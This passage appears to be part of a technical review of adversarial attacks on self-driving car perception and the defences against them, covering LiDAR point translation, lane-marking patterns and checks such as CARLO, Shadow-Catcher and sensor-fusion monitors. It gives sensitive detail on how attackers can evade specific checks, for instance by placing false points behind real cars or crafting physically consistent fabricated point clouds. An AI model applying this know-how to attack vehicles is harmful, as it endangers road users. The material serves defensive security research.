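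Across 100 nuScenes scenes, MIRAGE reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44, or by 57.7%. In a separate test on 100 scenes, a MIRAGE attack meant to add a false boundary raised the average from 9.01 to 10.89. An ordinary pixel attack suppressed more boundaries (72%), but using it to add boundaries reduced the number detected.

Cleaning the images left most of the suppression in place and had mixed results against false boundaries. JPEG compression removed only about 7% of the added detections, and a median filter removed 32%. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, eliminated about 78%.

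Wang and colleagues report that suppressing boundaries corrupted 96% of planned paths, but they count a path as corrupted if its cost increases at all. By the same measure, a printed patch in the injection test corrupted 87% of paths, though it barely changed the number of detections. The share of paths that crossed a real boundary is more useful, and it was 52% after suppression. Even without an attack, that share reached 24% to 28% in groups of scenes chosen because the mapping software had done worst on them.

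The team also drew rough versions of two of the patterns in chalk on a closed road. A real lane divider disappeared from the map in one test, and a false pedestrian crossing appeared in the other. But the team didn't compare the patterns with arbitrary chalk marks, so the tests can't show that the particular patterns mattered.

### What each attack changes

The table compares these attacks with the LiDAR frustum attack.

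| Attack | Range | Bearing | Speed | Object identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR frustum attack | Changes | Stays nearly the same | False speed if the shift grows over time | Camera still identifies the real vehicle |
| MadRadar | Attacker chooses it | Must match the transmitter's direction | Attacker chooses it | False echo replaces the real vehicle's |
| Fixed pattern on a vehicle | May shift slightly | May shift slightly | False drift towards the car's path | Stays the same |
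| MIRAGE | Can place a false boundary at a chosen distance | Not a separate target | None, since the road is static | Adds or removes parts of the road |

Genuine radar data would help most against a frustum attack on a vehicle straight ahead, where the false motion is along the line of sight. It would help less against the fixed pattern, because radar measures only closing speed and can't rule out a slow sideways drift.

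## Why training a more robust detector does not reveal a moved object

Many defences for neural networks aim to make the network harder to fool. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that this approach cannot stop a translation attack. If an attacker moves a car's LiDAR points from 25 to 32 metres, the detector already reads the false data correctly, so training it to read data more reliably won't help.

### What training and certificates can guarantee

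In adversarial training, developers attack the detector during training and add the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The detector learns to resist similar attacks, but Huang and colleagues point out that this gives no rigorous guarantee against future ones.

Certified robustness gives a guarantee, but only for changes up to a stated size. One common method, randomized smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of the input with different random noise and takes the median result. A small change to the input can shift the median only slightly, so developers can calculate the worst result that any attack of that size could cause. *MMCert* (2024) gives a lower bound of this kind for models that combine several types of data, if the attacker's changes to each type stay within a limit.

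For LiDAR, let $M$ be the total change to the point cloud, the square root of the sum of every point's squared movement. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the median after an attack can be no lower than the result that stood at the fraction

$$\underline q=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{M}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the noisy results before it, counting from the lowest. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of half a metre, a total change of 0.5 metres puts the bound at the 16th percentile. A change of 1.5 metres puts it at the lowest 0.13%, so 1,000 noisy copies would leave only about one result to base it on.

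For a car with 238 points, a total change (L2 norm) of 1.5 metres allows each point to move about 10 centimetres. Moving the whole car back 7 metres is a total change of 108 metres. A certificate for changes of up to 1.5 metres would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover this attack.

### Why the box follows the points

Hallyburton and Pajic base their argument on a property called equivariance:

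$$f(Tx)=T f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the point cloud, $f$ is the detector and $T$ shifts positions by a fixed amount. Shifting the points shifts the box by the same amount. Designers want this property because a network that learns to recognize a car in one place can then recognize it elsewhere without new examples. The property also means that a car's points keep the features of a real car after an attacker moves them. Hallyburton and Pajic conclude that "no amount of sub-sampling or ensembling" can prevent a translation attack.

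Subsampling runs the detector on many random selections of the points and combines the results. It can give a guarantee when most selections contain none of the attacker's points. If an attacker adds 20 points to a car's 238, a random selection of 8 points has a 52% chance of containing no false ones. With 9 points, the chance falls below half, and most detectors need more than 9 to find a car. If the attacker has moved all 238 points, every selection that contains the car has it at the false position. An ensemble of different detectors has the same problem, since they all receive the same false points.

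Hallyburton and Pajic support the argument with general work on the geometry of neural networks, not an experiment. The equation also simplifies the attack by describing a shift of the whole scene, whereas an attacker moves one car and leaves the road and buildings in place. A detector that uses the surroundings could therefore respond differently to the moved car.

A simpler argument doesn't depend on equivariance. Suppose the attacker's point cloud is identical to the one a real car at 32 metres would produce. However it is trained, a detector that uses only this point cloud must give the same answer in both cases, so if it rejected the false car, it would also miss the real one. But the argument requires a perfect forgery, and it no longer applies once the software can also use a camera image, earlier frames or another sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic's own proposal uses such evidence by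 comparing the relations between objects in camera and LiDAR data.

### Staying detected and staying in the right place

Certificates exist for larger movements. COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues, covers a car ahead that turns by up to 30 degrees or stands 10 to 15 metres away. They apply it separately to the requirements that the detector report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 and that the predicted 3D box overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

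COMMIT divides the large movement into steps small enough for smoothing to handle:

1. It splits the range from 10 to 15 metres into 500 steps of 1 centimetre, or the range of angles into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees.
2. For each step, a driving simulator produces the camera image and point cloud. The detector then runs on 1,000 noisy copies of both.
3. A version of the formula above limits how much the result could change within the step. It replaces $M/\sigma$ with $\sqrt{M_x^2/\sigma_x^2+M_p^2/\sigma_p^2}$, which combines the changes in the image ($x$) and the point cloud ($p$).
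4. For detection, COMMIT takes the lowest possible confidence over all steps. For location, it finds the range of possible values for each of the box's seven numbers, then calculates a lower limit on the IoU of any box within those ranges.

The resulting guarantee holds with 95% statistical confidence. It also relies on the assumption that the scene never changes more within a step than between the step's two ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on sample images but could not prove it.

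The table covers five detectors, each tested in 62 simulated scenarios for each type of movement. It shows the share of scenarios in which each detector met a requirement at every distance from 10 to 15 metres. The "tested" columns give results for the original detectors at 5,000 distances, and the "certified" columns give the guaranteed results for the smoothed versions.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, tested | Location, tested | Confidence, certified | Location, certified |
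|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 27% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 65% | 81% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Camera and LiDAR | 21% | 97% | 85% | 0% |

A detector can be guaranteed to detect a car without being guaranteed to locate it accurately. COMMIT certified that smoothed MVX-Net would detect the car in 85% of scenarios, but could not guarantee its location in any of them. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it certified that FocalsConv would detect the car in all 62 scenarios, but could not certify the location in any. This was partly a real weakness in FocalsConv, since for rotations of up to 15 degrees there was always some angle at which its IoU fell below 0.5. The IoU stayed above 0.3 in 97% of scenarios, so the boxes there were inaccurate but still overlapped the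 car's true position.

Huang and colleagues report certified detection in all rotation scenarios and certified location in 53%, but these figures come from different detectors. The 53% is for CLOCs, which was certified for detection in only half of the scenarios.

Of COMMIT's two guarantees, only the one for location could help against a translation attack, because the car stays detected throughout. But that guarantee assumes accurate sensor data, since the car in COMMIT's scenarios has really moved. A detector scores well by placing the car where the data indicates, so it will also follow false LiDAR points.

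A certificate against translation would have to cover a different change, in which the LiDAR points move but the camera image and the correct box stay the same. For a car 5 metres long, an IoU of 0.5 would allow an error of about 1.7 metres along the road. Huang and colleagues say that COMMIT can handle other transformations that a few numbers can describe, so it could probably express this one, but they didn't test it.

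Developers could adversarially train a fusion model on moved LiDAR points paired with the unchanged image and the object's true position. The model might learn to give LiDAR less weight when it conflicts with the image, so the claim that hardening cannot work seems too strong. But the network would then be checking the sensors against each other, and it would have to rely on the camera's much weaker estimate of distance. That could make the detector less accurate in ordinary driving, where the LiDAR is nearly always right.

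COMMIT also falls well short of the displacements described in earlier sections. Huang and colleagues stopped at 15 metres because all the detectors became much worse there, while the frustum attack can move a car by tens of metres. COMMIT also needs a simulator to show the car at every position, so it can certify chosen scenes before deployment but not a new scene during a drive.

### Resisting removal but accepting phantoms

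A translation removes a car from one place and adds one in another, so a hardened detector would have to resist both removal and addition. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues found that, among nine detectors, those better at resisting one were usually worse at resisting the other. The two rankings had a strong negative correlation ($R^2=0.87$).

Removing LiDAR points across a 60-degree sector hid the target from CenterPoint 77% of the time, but from PTT, which uses up to 32 frames, only 50% of the time. When the attack instead added a stationary phantom with 500 to 1,000 points, PTT detected it as a real object 50% of the time and CenterPoint 32%.

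Zhang, Panse and colleagues then gave another detector a memory of which spaces had been occupied, so that it could compare each new scan with the expected scene. The success rate of removal across 60 degrees fell from 87% to 82%, but injection became more successful in five of the six tests, by up to 6 percentage points. The memory helped the detector fill in a missing car but did not make it much better at rejecting an extra one. These tests used removal and injection separately, so the results for a combined attack could differ.

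Training a more robust detector can still make a laser attack more difficult. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite robust detectors and modern LiDARs as reasons why false objects within 5 metres of the car remain hard to create.

### Too many points for the distance

A moved car is rarely a perfect forgery. LiDAR beams spread out, so a car twice as far away covers half as many beams across and half as many from top to bottom. The number of points on it therefore falls roughly with the square of its distance:

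$$N(r)\approx N_0\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2.$$

The KITTI car with 238 points at 25 metres should have only about 145 at 32 metres. If an attacker moves all 238 points to 32 metres, the car has 64% more points than it should.

Malicious code that can change only the distance of each point causes a second error. The points stay on their original beams, which are further apart at 32 metres, so the car appears 28% wider and taller. A car 1.8 metres wide measures 2.3 metres, although its outline still matches the camera image exactly. To preserve the car's real size, the attacker would have to turn the outer points into a plausible background. The table gives both errors for other displacements, calculated from the same geometry.

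| Car at 25 m moved to | Points a real car would have | Width if all 238 points stay on their beams |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 661 | 1.1 m |
| 27 m | 204 | 1.9 m |
| 32 m | 145 | 2.3 m |
| 40 m | 93 | 2.9 m |
| 50 m | 60 | 3.6 m |

Some detectors may be sensitive to these differences, which would make them only partly equivariant. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two recent and two older detectors against five attacks and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. They blame the training data, which they think leads detectors to memorise typical shapes and point densities instead of learning to notice geometric inconsistencies. In one test on nuScenes, small changes to the points' coordinates reduced CenterPoint's average precision for cars by 65.5%, while adding points reduced it by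 only 3.9%.

The COMMIT results also show that distance affects detectors. SECOND's confidence fell below 0.8 within 5 metres of movement in every scenario, though its box usually stayed accurate. But a real car at 15 metres returns less than half as many points as at 10 metres, so the drop may be due to the car's position, the sparser data, or both. The test also doesn't show how SECOND would respond to a car with too many points.

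A detector that responds to an unusual density still may not reveal an attack. At most, it gives the car a lower confidence score, as it might for a distant or partly hidden car. If the score drops far enough, the car disappears from the list of detected objects, which turns the translation into a removal. The usual measures of robustness don't depend on whether the detector notices the displacement either. Chandorkar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misclassifies the object or its confidence falls below 0.15. By that measure, a detector that reports a car 7 metres from its true position with high confidence has resisted the attack, although they measure position errors separately.

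Separate software could compare an object's point count with the count expected at its reported distance, as some physics-based checks do with density and shadows. Small displacements would be hard to catch. A car moved from 25 to 27 metres has only 17% too many points, and real cars vary by about as much. For example, another KITTI car, at 16 metres, had 492 points, 15% fewer than the formula predicts from the car at 25 metres.

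A laser attack leaves the opposite evidence. When 20 false points lead Frustum PointNets to report a car at 32 metres, that car has far fewer points than the 145 expected. The low count alone wouldn't prove an attack, because the real car at 25 metres seems to be blocking the view of the reported one. To detect the attack, the software would have to identify that the points blocking the view also belong to a car, which the detector hasn't reported.

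## Checks based on physics and on motion over time

A solid car blocks laser beams, so few LiDAR returns should come from behind it, and the road just behind it should be empty of points. A car that was there a tenth of a second ago should also still be close by. Several research groups have built checks on these expectations that need only LiDAR data. Most of the checks run alongside the detector and delete any object that fails. Their designers mainly wanted to catch injected objects, typically a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead in an empty lane, made from at most 200 points.

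### Beams that pass through a car

After showing that detectors accept a nearby car with only 60 points, Sun and colleagues proposed a check called CARLO. It takes each detected box and the point cloud, and applies two tests. The first divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and calculates the share that is free space:

$$f=\frac{\text{cells that a beam passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}}.$$

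The near side of a real car stops the beams, so most of the box is hidden and $f$ is low. Sixty scattered points let most beams continue, so $f$ is high. On KITTI data, the values of $f$ for real and false cars did not overlap, even when Sun and colleagues allowed for errors in the boxes.

Tracing the beams takes about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as detection itself. The second test takes 5 milliseconds. It counts the LiDAR points in the directions that the box covers and calculates what share of them lie behind it:

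$$g=\frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}}+N_{\text{inside}}+N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

Points from the road surface make $g$ less reliable, so CARLO uses $g$ to decide the clear cases and calculates $f$ only for the rest.

CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5% when the attack used 200 false points, and to an average of 5.5% across all attack sizes. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and the few real cars among them were all at least 40 metres away. But every test scene contained a false car. In ordinary traffic, almost every detection is real, so a much larger share of the rejections would be mistakes.

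Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that shrinks the false car's box to reduce $f$, and CARLO still caught it. They expected CARLO to fail if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points, enough to imitate a complete car. Sato and colleagues have since injected more than 6,000 points into an older sensor.

CARLO also works poorly for pedestrians. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) placed 60 pedestrians from KITTI 6 metres ahead, once with all their points and once with only 60 points each. Both times, $f$ was zero for most of them, because a pedestrian's box is so small that even a few points leave hardly any free space.

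### Missing shadows

Their own check uses the empty region behind an object, which they call its 3D shadow. They found one for 597 of 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes. For an object of height $h$ whose far side is at distance $d$, a LiDAR at height $H$ should record no road surface over a length

$$l=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}.$$

With the LiDAR 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 10 metres away casts a shadow 30 metres long.

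Shadow-Catcher looks for points in this region up to 20 centimetres above the road. It gives a high weight to points just behind the object or near the middle of the shadow and a low weight to points at the edges, where an imprecise box could explain them. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 raises an alarm.

Injected points also create some shadow. A LiDAR that keeps one return per beam loses a real point for each false one, so 200 false points can erase up to 200 points from the road behind them. Many real points remain at 5 to 10 metres, where a patch of road 2 metres square returned an average of 859. At 15 to 20 metres the average was only 196, so Hau and colleagues put the effective range of their check at 10 metres.

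Within that range, it detected 94% of false cars, pedestrians and cyclists and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. Most of the false objects it missed stood where the LiDAR had recorded no road surface. The false alarms came from real objects with something larger behind them.

### Judging points and parts of a car

Sun and colleagues' second defence, SVF, changes the detector itself. A first network processes the scene as viewed from the LiDAR, so that a partly hidden car appears next to whatever is hiding it. This network scores each point by its probability of belonging to a vehicle, and the 3D detector then receives the points with their scores. Points on real vehicles scored 0.73 on average, and those from an optimised attack scored less than 0.08.

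SVF reduced the average success rate of injection attacks to 2.3%, compared with 5.5% for CARLO. But developers have to retrain the detector, and its average precision for cars that were moderately difficult to detect fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Two existing designs that also used the LiDAR's viewpoint were as easy to fool as the original PointPillars, because their decisions depended mostly on the 3D data.

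*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) checks a detected car in parts. The software divides the scene into vertical columns 1 metre square, and a small network predicts whether the points in each column belong to a real object. If too few of a car's columns are judged real, the software deletes the detection. The network also receives each point's distance, so it can learn how dense a real car's points should be at different ranges. A simpler fixed rule would reject real cars that are close by but partly hidden behind others, because they have few points, as fake cars do.

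In most tests, this check removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier check removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. The detectors became slightly more accurate on unattacked data because the check also removed some of their ordinary mistakes. Xiao and colleagues then optimised an attack against PointPillars and the check together. It succeeded about 45% of the time without the check and 13% to 22% with it. In simulated drives with Apollo, false cars caused hard braking in 2 of 15 cases without the check and in none with it. This is encouraging, but there were too few cases to estimate a rate.

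### Objects without a past

A false car that suddenly appears in an empty lane has no history in earlier frames, but the tracker's gate doesn't flag it because the gate only limits which detections can join an existing track. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) addresses this with a network that uses the previous 20 frames to predict which parts of the road a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian should now occupy. The check, 3D-TC2, raises an alarm if a detected box lies mostly on ground where the network predicted something else. It caught over 98% of false cars but only 47% to 57% of false pedestrians, partly because the prediction network was poor at recognizing real pedestrians.

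Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points themselves, so their check doesn't depend on a detector's boxes.

1. The software estimates how each point moved from one frame to the next, with a penalty for pulling apart points that belong together.
2. It moves the points from the last 10 frames to where they should be now and adds the new frame.
3. It groups neighbouring points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point.
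4. If enough new points remain, it raises an alarm.

The table gives their results on nuScenes. The false-alarm column gives the share of unattacked frames that each check flagged, and the other columns give the share of attacked frames that it caught. The dense attacks used up to 200 points and the sparse ones up to 64.

| Check | False alarms, dense settings | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | False alarms, sparse settings | Sparse car |
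|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 21% | 99% | 95% | 57% | 17% | 54% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 9.3% | 85% |

CARLO did hardly better than chance, though it had done much better in its original evaluation. Cho and colleagues attribute this to boxes that don't fit their objects tightly. Two other differences probably contributed. The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64, so real cars have fewer points in nuScenes, and a single wrongly rejected object is enough to flag a whole frame.

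ADoPT's reported figures are somewhat optimistic because Cho and colleagues chose different clustering thresholds for dense and sparse attacks, while software in a real car would have to use one setting for both. The check also took 2.1 seconds (21 frames at 10 frames a second), whereas the tracker by Chiu and colleagues can start a track after three frames. A faster version of the check took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

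The larger problem for translation is that 3D-TC2 and ADoPT were tested only on attacks lasting a single frame, with no attack in the earlier frames. Cho and colleagues suggest that deleting false points immediately would keep them out of the history, but with a delay of 2.1 seconds they would already be in it. A car whose apparent position an attacker shifts gradually also has a history of real detections. In its setting for sparse attacks, ADoPT joins points up to 0.75 metres apart, so a car given a false drift of half a metre per frame, or 5 metres per second, could still pass as the same object.

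Cho and colleagues found that ADoPT tends to miss false points that touch a real object. They consider this mostly harmless because the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That is reasonable for an injection attack, but in a translation attack, the attacker wants the car to misjudge where the real object is.

### Re-tests under the frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues wrote their own versions of CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher because no source code was available. They confirmed that CARLO and SVF stop most isolated false cars placed 5 to 8 metres ahead. But at 30 metres, CARLO could hardly distinguish a false car made of 200 points from a real one. Fewer beams cross a distant box, so real and false cars give similar ratios.

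An attacker could therefore start a false car at 40 metres and move it closer, giving the tracker time to build a track before CARLO becomes effective. CARLO works best at very close range, where Zhang, Luo and colleagues noted that false cars are hardest to inject.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack by placing 10 to 200 false points between 5 and 16 metres behind real vehicles, and ran nearly 25,000 attacks against each defence. CARLO let through 92% of the attacks that had fooled the PIXOR detector and over 99% of those that had fooled each of the other six detectors. SVF, which they tested only with PointPillars, let through 90% of the attacks that had fooled that detector.

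CARLO fails because the false car is behind the real one. The real car stops most beams before they reach the false car, so few points lie behind the false car and most of its box counts as hidden. It looks like a partly hidden car, which CARLO has to accept. If the attacker placed the false car in front of the real one, many of the real car's points would lie behind it, and CARLO counts such points. The rates of 92% and above therefore apply to attacks that move a vehicle away and probably overstate the success of attacks that move it closer.

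Shadow-Catcher missed 58% to 91% of the attacks on PointPillars and the four fusion models. It also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, which would make it unusable.

These results are far worse than the original ones, and Hallyburton and colleagues got weak results even against isolated false cars. They give three reasons: Hau and colleagues tuned their settings on their test data, used only 200 scenes with three patterns of false points, and took the boxes of real objects from KITTI's labels. An autonomous vehicle on the road has only the boxes its detector predicts. If a box is slightly off, the predicted shadow is too, and ordinary road points fall inside it.

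A faulty reimplementation could also have contributed, but Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem with their own version. On unattacked data, Shadow-Catcher with the original threshold of 0.2 reduced PointPillars' average precision for cars from 72% to 51%. Higher thresholds avoided most of this loss, but Shadow-Catcher then removed fewer false cars than Xiao and colleagues' own check.

The re-tests came before ADoPT and the check by Xiao and colleagues, so they don't show how well either would detect a frustum attack. A sparse cluster behind a real car resembles the partly hidden cars that Xiao and colleagues trained their network to accept. But the clusters in a frustum attack can be random, and a network that examines each part of a car might detect that their shape is wrong.

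### How a check can remove a real car

A check that deletes objects gives an attacker a new way to hide real ones. CARLO treats points behind a car as evidence that the car is fake, so an attacker can add points behind a real car to make CARLO reject it. In simulation, Hallyburton and colleagues added 200 random points behind real vehicles, and CARLO rejected more than 40% of the vehicles at 50 metres.

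Adding points behind a car raises $g$ more when the car is far away, because far cars have few points of their own. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 2,040 points on a KITTI car at 5 to 10 metres and 36 at 45 to 50 metres. If we ignore the road surface, 200 points behind the near car raise $g$ to 9%, while 200 behind the far car raise it to 85%. A LiDAR that keeps one return per beam may not be able to record 200 extra points in such a small area. The attacker could instead replace 18 of the far car's 36 points, which would raise $g$ from 0 to 50%.

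This weakness could make a frustum attack worse. Suppose false points behind a real car lead a LiDAR-only detector to report a second car as well as the real one. CARLO would probably accept the false car because the real one hides it, and it would also count the false points against the real car. If it accepted the false car and rejected the real one, it would turn an injection into a translation. Hallyburton and colleagues measured the two effects separately, so how often they would occur together is unknown.

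Hau and colleagues anticipated an attack of this kind on shadows. Because their score is an average, a single false point in the middle of an empty shadow can trigger the alarm. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that examines how the points are grouped. The road behind a false car contains many clusters of points, while a shadow with a few injected points contains hardly any. Hau and colleagues calculated that if a real object's shadow was initially empty, an attacker would need to inject at least 200 points to make the object look false. The lasers they considered could inject no more than 200, but later equipment can inject more.

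Whether a wrongly deleted car leads to an accident depends on the tracker. Xiao and colleagues argue that occasional deletions matter little because a tracker with a long memory keeps tracking the car through them, but some trackers drop an object after two missed frames. Xiao and colleagues also put the chance of missing a distant object for several frames in a row below 0.1%, but that figure can only describe accidental errors, because an attacker can cause the same error in every frame.

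### Which false positions physics can expose

An isolated false car within about 10 metres is the easiest to detect if the attacker can inject only a few hundred points. Too many beams pass through it, the road behind it is visible, and its points are too sparse for its distance.

If an attacker makes a real car appear closer, the lidar points still coming from its true position conflict with the false position. The attacker can remove those points only by replacing them. For the KITTI car at 25 metres, that means replacing 238 points, already more than the 200 that attackers could inject with lasers when these checks first appeared.

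Moving a car further away also leaves a contradiction, but CARLO produces the wrong result from it. Suppose the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and a real car 1.5 metres high extends from 25 to 29 metres. If a second car of the same height were directly behind it at 32 metres, only its top 5 centimetres would be visible over the first car's roof. Any lower point on the second car would mean that light had passed through the first, which is possible at a window but not through most of the body. Software could compare the two positions, detect that they are incompatible, and keep the one with more points, but CARLO checks each box separately.

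The real car's shadow also still begins at the car's true position. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search the point cloud for empty regions and work out where the objects causing them are. They report that the method matches shadows to objects with high accuracy and estimates distance precisely. They developed it for objects that an attacker has hidden from the detector, but it might also recover a car's true position after a frustum attack.

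An attacker who can rewrite the point cloud can remove these contradictions. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tested false data in the point clouds that vehicles share. When no beam in the false data passed through a solid object, CARLO performed close to random guessing and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Malicious code in a car's own LiDAR could also avoid such beams. To make another vehicle appear in a false position, it would also have to give that vehicle the right number of points and the right width for its new distance, and fill in the road where the vehicle really is. If the false position then changed no faster than a real vehicle could drive, each frame and each change between frames would be physically possible, so no check that uses only this LiDAR's data could distinguish the false position from a real one.

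## Checks that compare one sensor or model with another

A false position that looks genuine in the LiDAR data can still conflict with another sensor's data. After a frustum attack, the camera image shows the real car at its real size, and radar echoes come from its true distance. Many checks can miss this conflict because they compare positions in the image, which a frustum attack leaves almost unchanged.

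### Three tests in the image plane

In *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, Liu and Park (2021) proposed LIFE, which looks for faults, miscalibration and attacks in cars that have stereo cameras and a LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that a frustum attack passes all three of LIFE's tests. In their KITTI example, 20 false points made Frustum PointNets report a car at 32 metres instead of 25.

1. Object matching. LIFE projects the LiDAR detections into the image and compares them with the camera's detections. A car-sized box at 32 metres lands on the image of the real car, with an IoU of about 0.6, so the two match.
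2. Corresponding points. LIFE picks a small set of distinctive points in the camera images, works out their 3D positions and looks for a LiDAR point at each one. The points on the real car still have LiDAR returns near them. No distinctive point lies at 32 metres, so LIFE never checks the place where the false points are.
3. Sensor reliability. A trained model predicts what the sensor data should look like, and LIFE compares the prediction with the recorded data. It makes this comparison in the image plane too, where the false points fall inside the car's outline.

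Liu and Park had already reported that LIFE often misses false points behind or very near real objects. But Hallyburton and colleagues didn't run LIFE, so nobody has measured how often it misses a frustum attack.

Their argument about the second test also assumes that the real car's points stay in the data, as most do when a laser adds 20 points to the car's 238. If malicious code in the sensor moved all 238 points to 32 metres, the distinctive points at 25 metres would have no LiDAR returns near them. LIFE might then detect the attack if it had picked enough points on that car.

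### A track score for each sensor

LIFE checks for agreement in the current data. The data-asymmetry monitor, which Hallyburton and colleagues proposed in their 2023 study of malicious code in LiDARs, checks whether two sensors keep agreeing about the same track. It builds on the track score, which many trackers use to decide whether a track is real:

$$L=\log\frac{P_T}{P_F},$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the track is a real object and $P_F$ the probability that it is a false alarm. A detection that fits the track raises the score. If a sensor detects nothing there, the score changes by $\log(1-P_D)$, where $P_D$ is the sensor's usual probability of detecting a real object. This change is negative, and it is larger for a sensor that rarely misses anything.

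An ordinary tracker adds the changes from all sensors into one score and confirms the track when the total passes a threshold $\tau_c$. An attacker can exploit this by falsifying one sensor so consistently that its gains outweigh the other sensor's losses. The monitor therefore also keeps a separate score for each sensor, and accepts a confirmed track only if

$$\left|L_{\text{LiDAR}}-L_{\text{camera}}\right|<\tau_v.$$

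For illustration, suppose each fitting LiDAR detection adds 2 to the score, the camera detects 80% of real objects, $\tau_c$ is 3 and $\tau_v$ is 10. For a false car in an empty lane, the camera's score changes by $\log 0.2\approx-1.6$ per frame. For a real car that an attacker has moved along the line of sight, the camera's box still matches the track, perhaps a little less well, and adds 1.5. After eight frames, the scores are as follows.

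| Attack | LiDAR score | Camera score | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False car in an empty lane | 16 | −12.9 | 3.1 | 28.9 | Rejected |
| Real car moved along the line of sight | 16 | 12 | 28 | 4 | Accepted |

An ordinary tracker would accept both the false car and the moved one, since a total of 3.1 corresponds to a 96% probability that the false car is real. The monitor rejects the false car but accepts the moved one, because it compares how well each sensor supports the track, not the distance each would give.

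The published rule also sets no upper limit on the scores. In this example, a steady difference of 0.5 per frame would add up to the threshold after 20 frames even if the car were genuine. A working version would have to cap the scores or consider only recent frames.

### Matching tracks in three dimensions

Hallyburton and colleagues designed a second defence specifically for the frustum attack. It uses monocular 3D detection instead of 2D camera boxes. A network estimates an object's 3D box from a single image, judging distance from context such as the usual size of a car.

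Two identical Kalman filters then track the LiDAR's and the camera's 3D boxes separately, and the software matches the resulting tracks by their positions in space. If a van is at 35 metres in the LiDAR track and at 20 metres in the same direction in the camera track, the two tracks are too far apart to match.

The software merges matched tracks by covariance intersection, a method for combining two estimates whose errors may be related. The method gives more weight to the more precise estimate, so a merged track takes its distance mostly from LiDAR. Protection against a false LiDAR distance therefore comes from the matching step. If the false distance is close enough to the camera's estimate to match, merging does little to correct it.

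The table compares both defences with ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion on the 36 KITTI scenes. As before, extra tracks are the average increase per frame, and false danger means the car wrongly judged itself unsafe.

| Attack and outcome | Ordinary fusion | Data-asymmetry monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: extra false tracks | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| False positive: scenes with added false danger | 56% | 25% | 3% |
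| Frustum translation: extra false tracks | 0.84 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Frustum translation: extra missed tracks | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Frustum translation: scenes with added false danger | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Object removal: extra missed tracks | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Track-to-track fusion stopped nearly all the false tracks. Hallyburton and colleagues report that frustum translation increased false tracks and unsafe frames by about 1%. The attack added false danger in 1% of the 135 nuScenes scenes with track-to-track fusion, compared with 57% with ordinary fusion and 41% with the monitor. Track-to-track fusion did worst against reverse replay, which added false danger in 14% of the KITTI scenes.

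The monitor did better against translation than the example above would suggest, probably because some of the moved cars no longer matched their camera boxes. If an attacker moves a car from 25 metres to 15 without changing its size, its IoU with the camera box falls to about 0.36. If the software requires a closer match than that, the camera's score for the track starts to fall. But the monitor failed in the case study that Hallyburton and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, where a false track replaced that of a real vehicle and headed straight for the autonomous vehicle.

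Both defences lost more real vehicles than ordinary fusion did under frustum translation and object removal. The difference is clearest for object removal, where ordinary fusion lost few tracks because the camera still detected the hidden vehicles. The two defences discarded tracks that only the camera supported, so they lost about seven times as many. Track-to-track fusion also missed slightly more real objects when there was no attack, but it lost fewer than ordinary fusion under the two replay attacks. With reverse replay on KITTI, it had 0.83 extra missed tracks per frame, compared with 1.45 for ordinary fusion.

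The 0% and 1% figures leave out any harm from missed vehicles, because the safety measure counts only false danger.

### An added object or a removed one

The missed tracks result from an ambiguity in any comparison of two sensors. If a car appears in the LiDAR data but not in the camera data, an attacker may have added a false car to the LiDAR data or removed a real one from the camera data, and the disagreement looks the same either way. Hallyburton and colleagues chose to treat every such object as false and remove it.

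Removing unmatched tracks works against injections but can make a translation worse. Suppose an attacker shifts the van's LiDAR track from 20 metres to 35. The camera track stays at 20 metres, so neither track has a match. The software removes both, and the lane looks empty. Ordinary fusion would at least have kept a van in the lane, though too far away.

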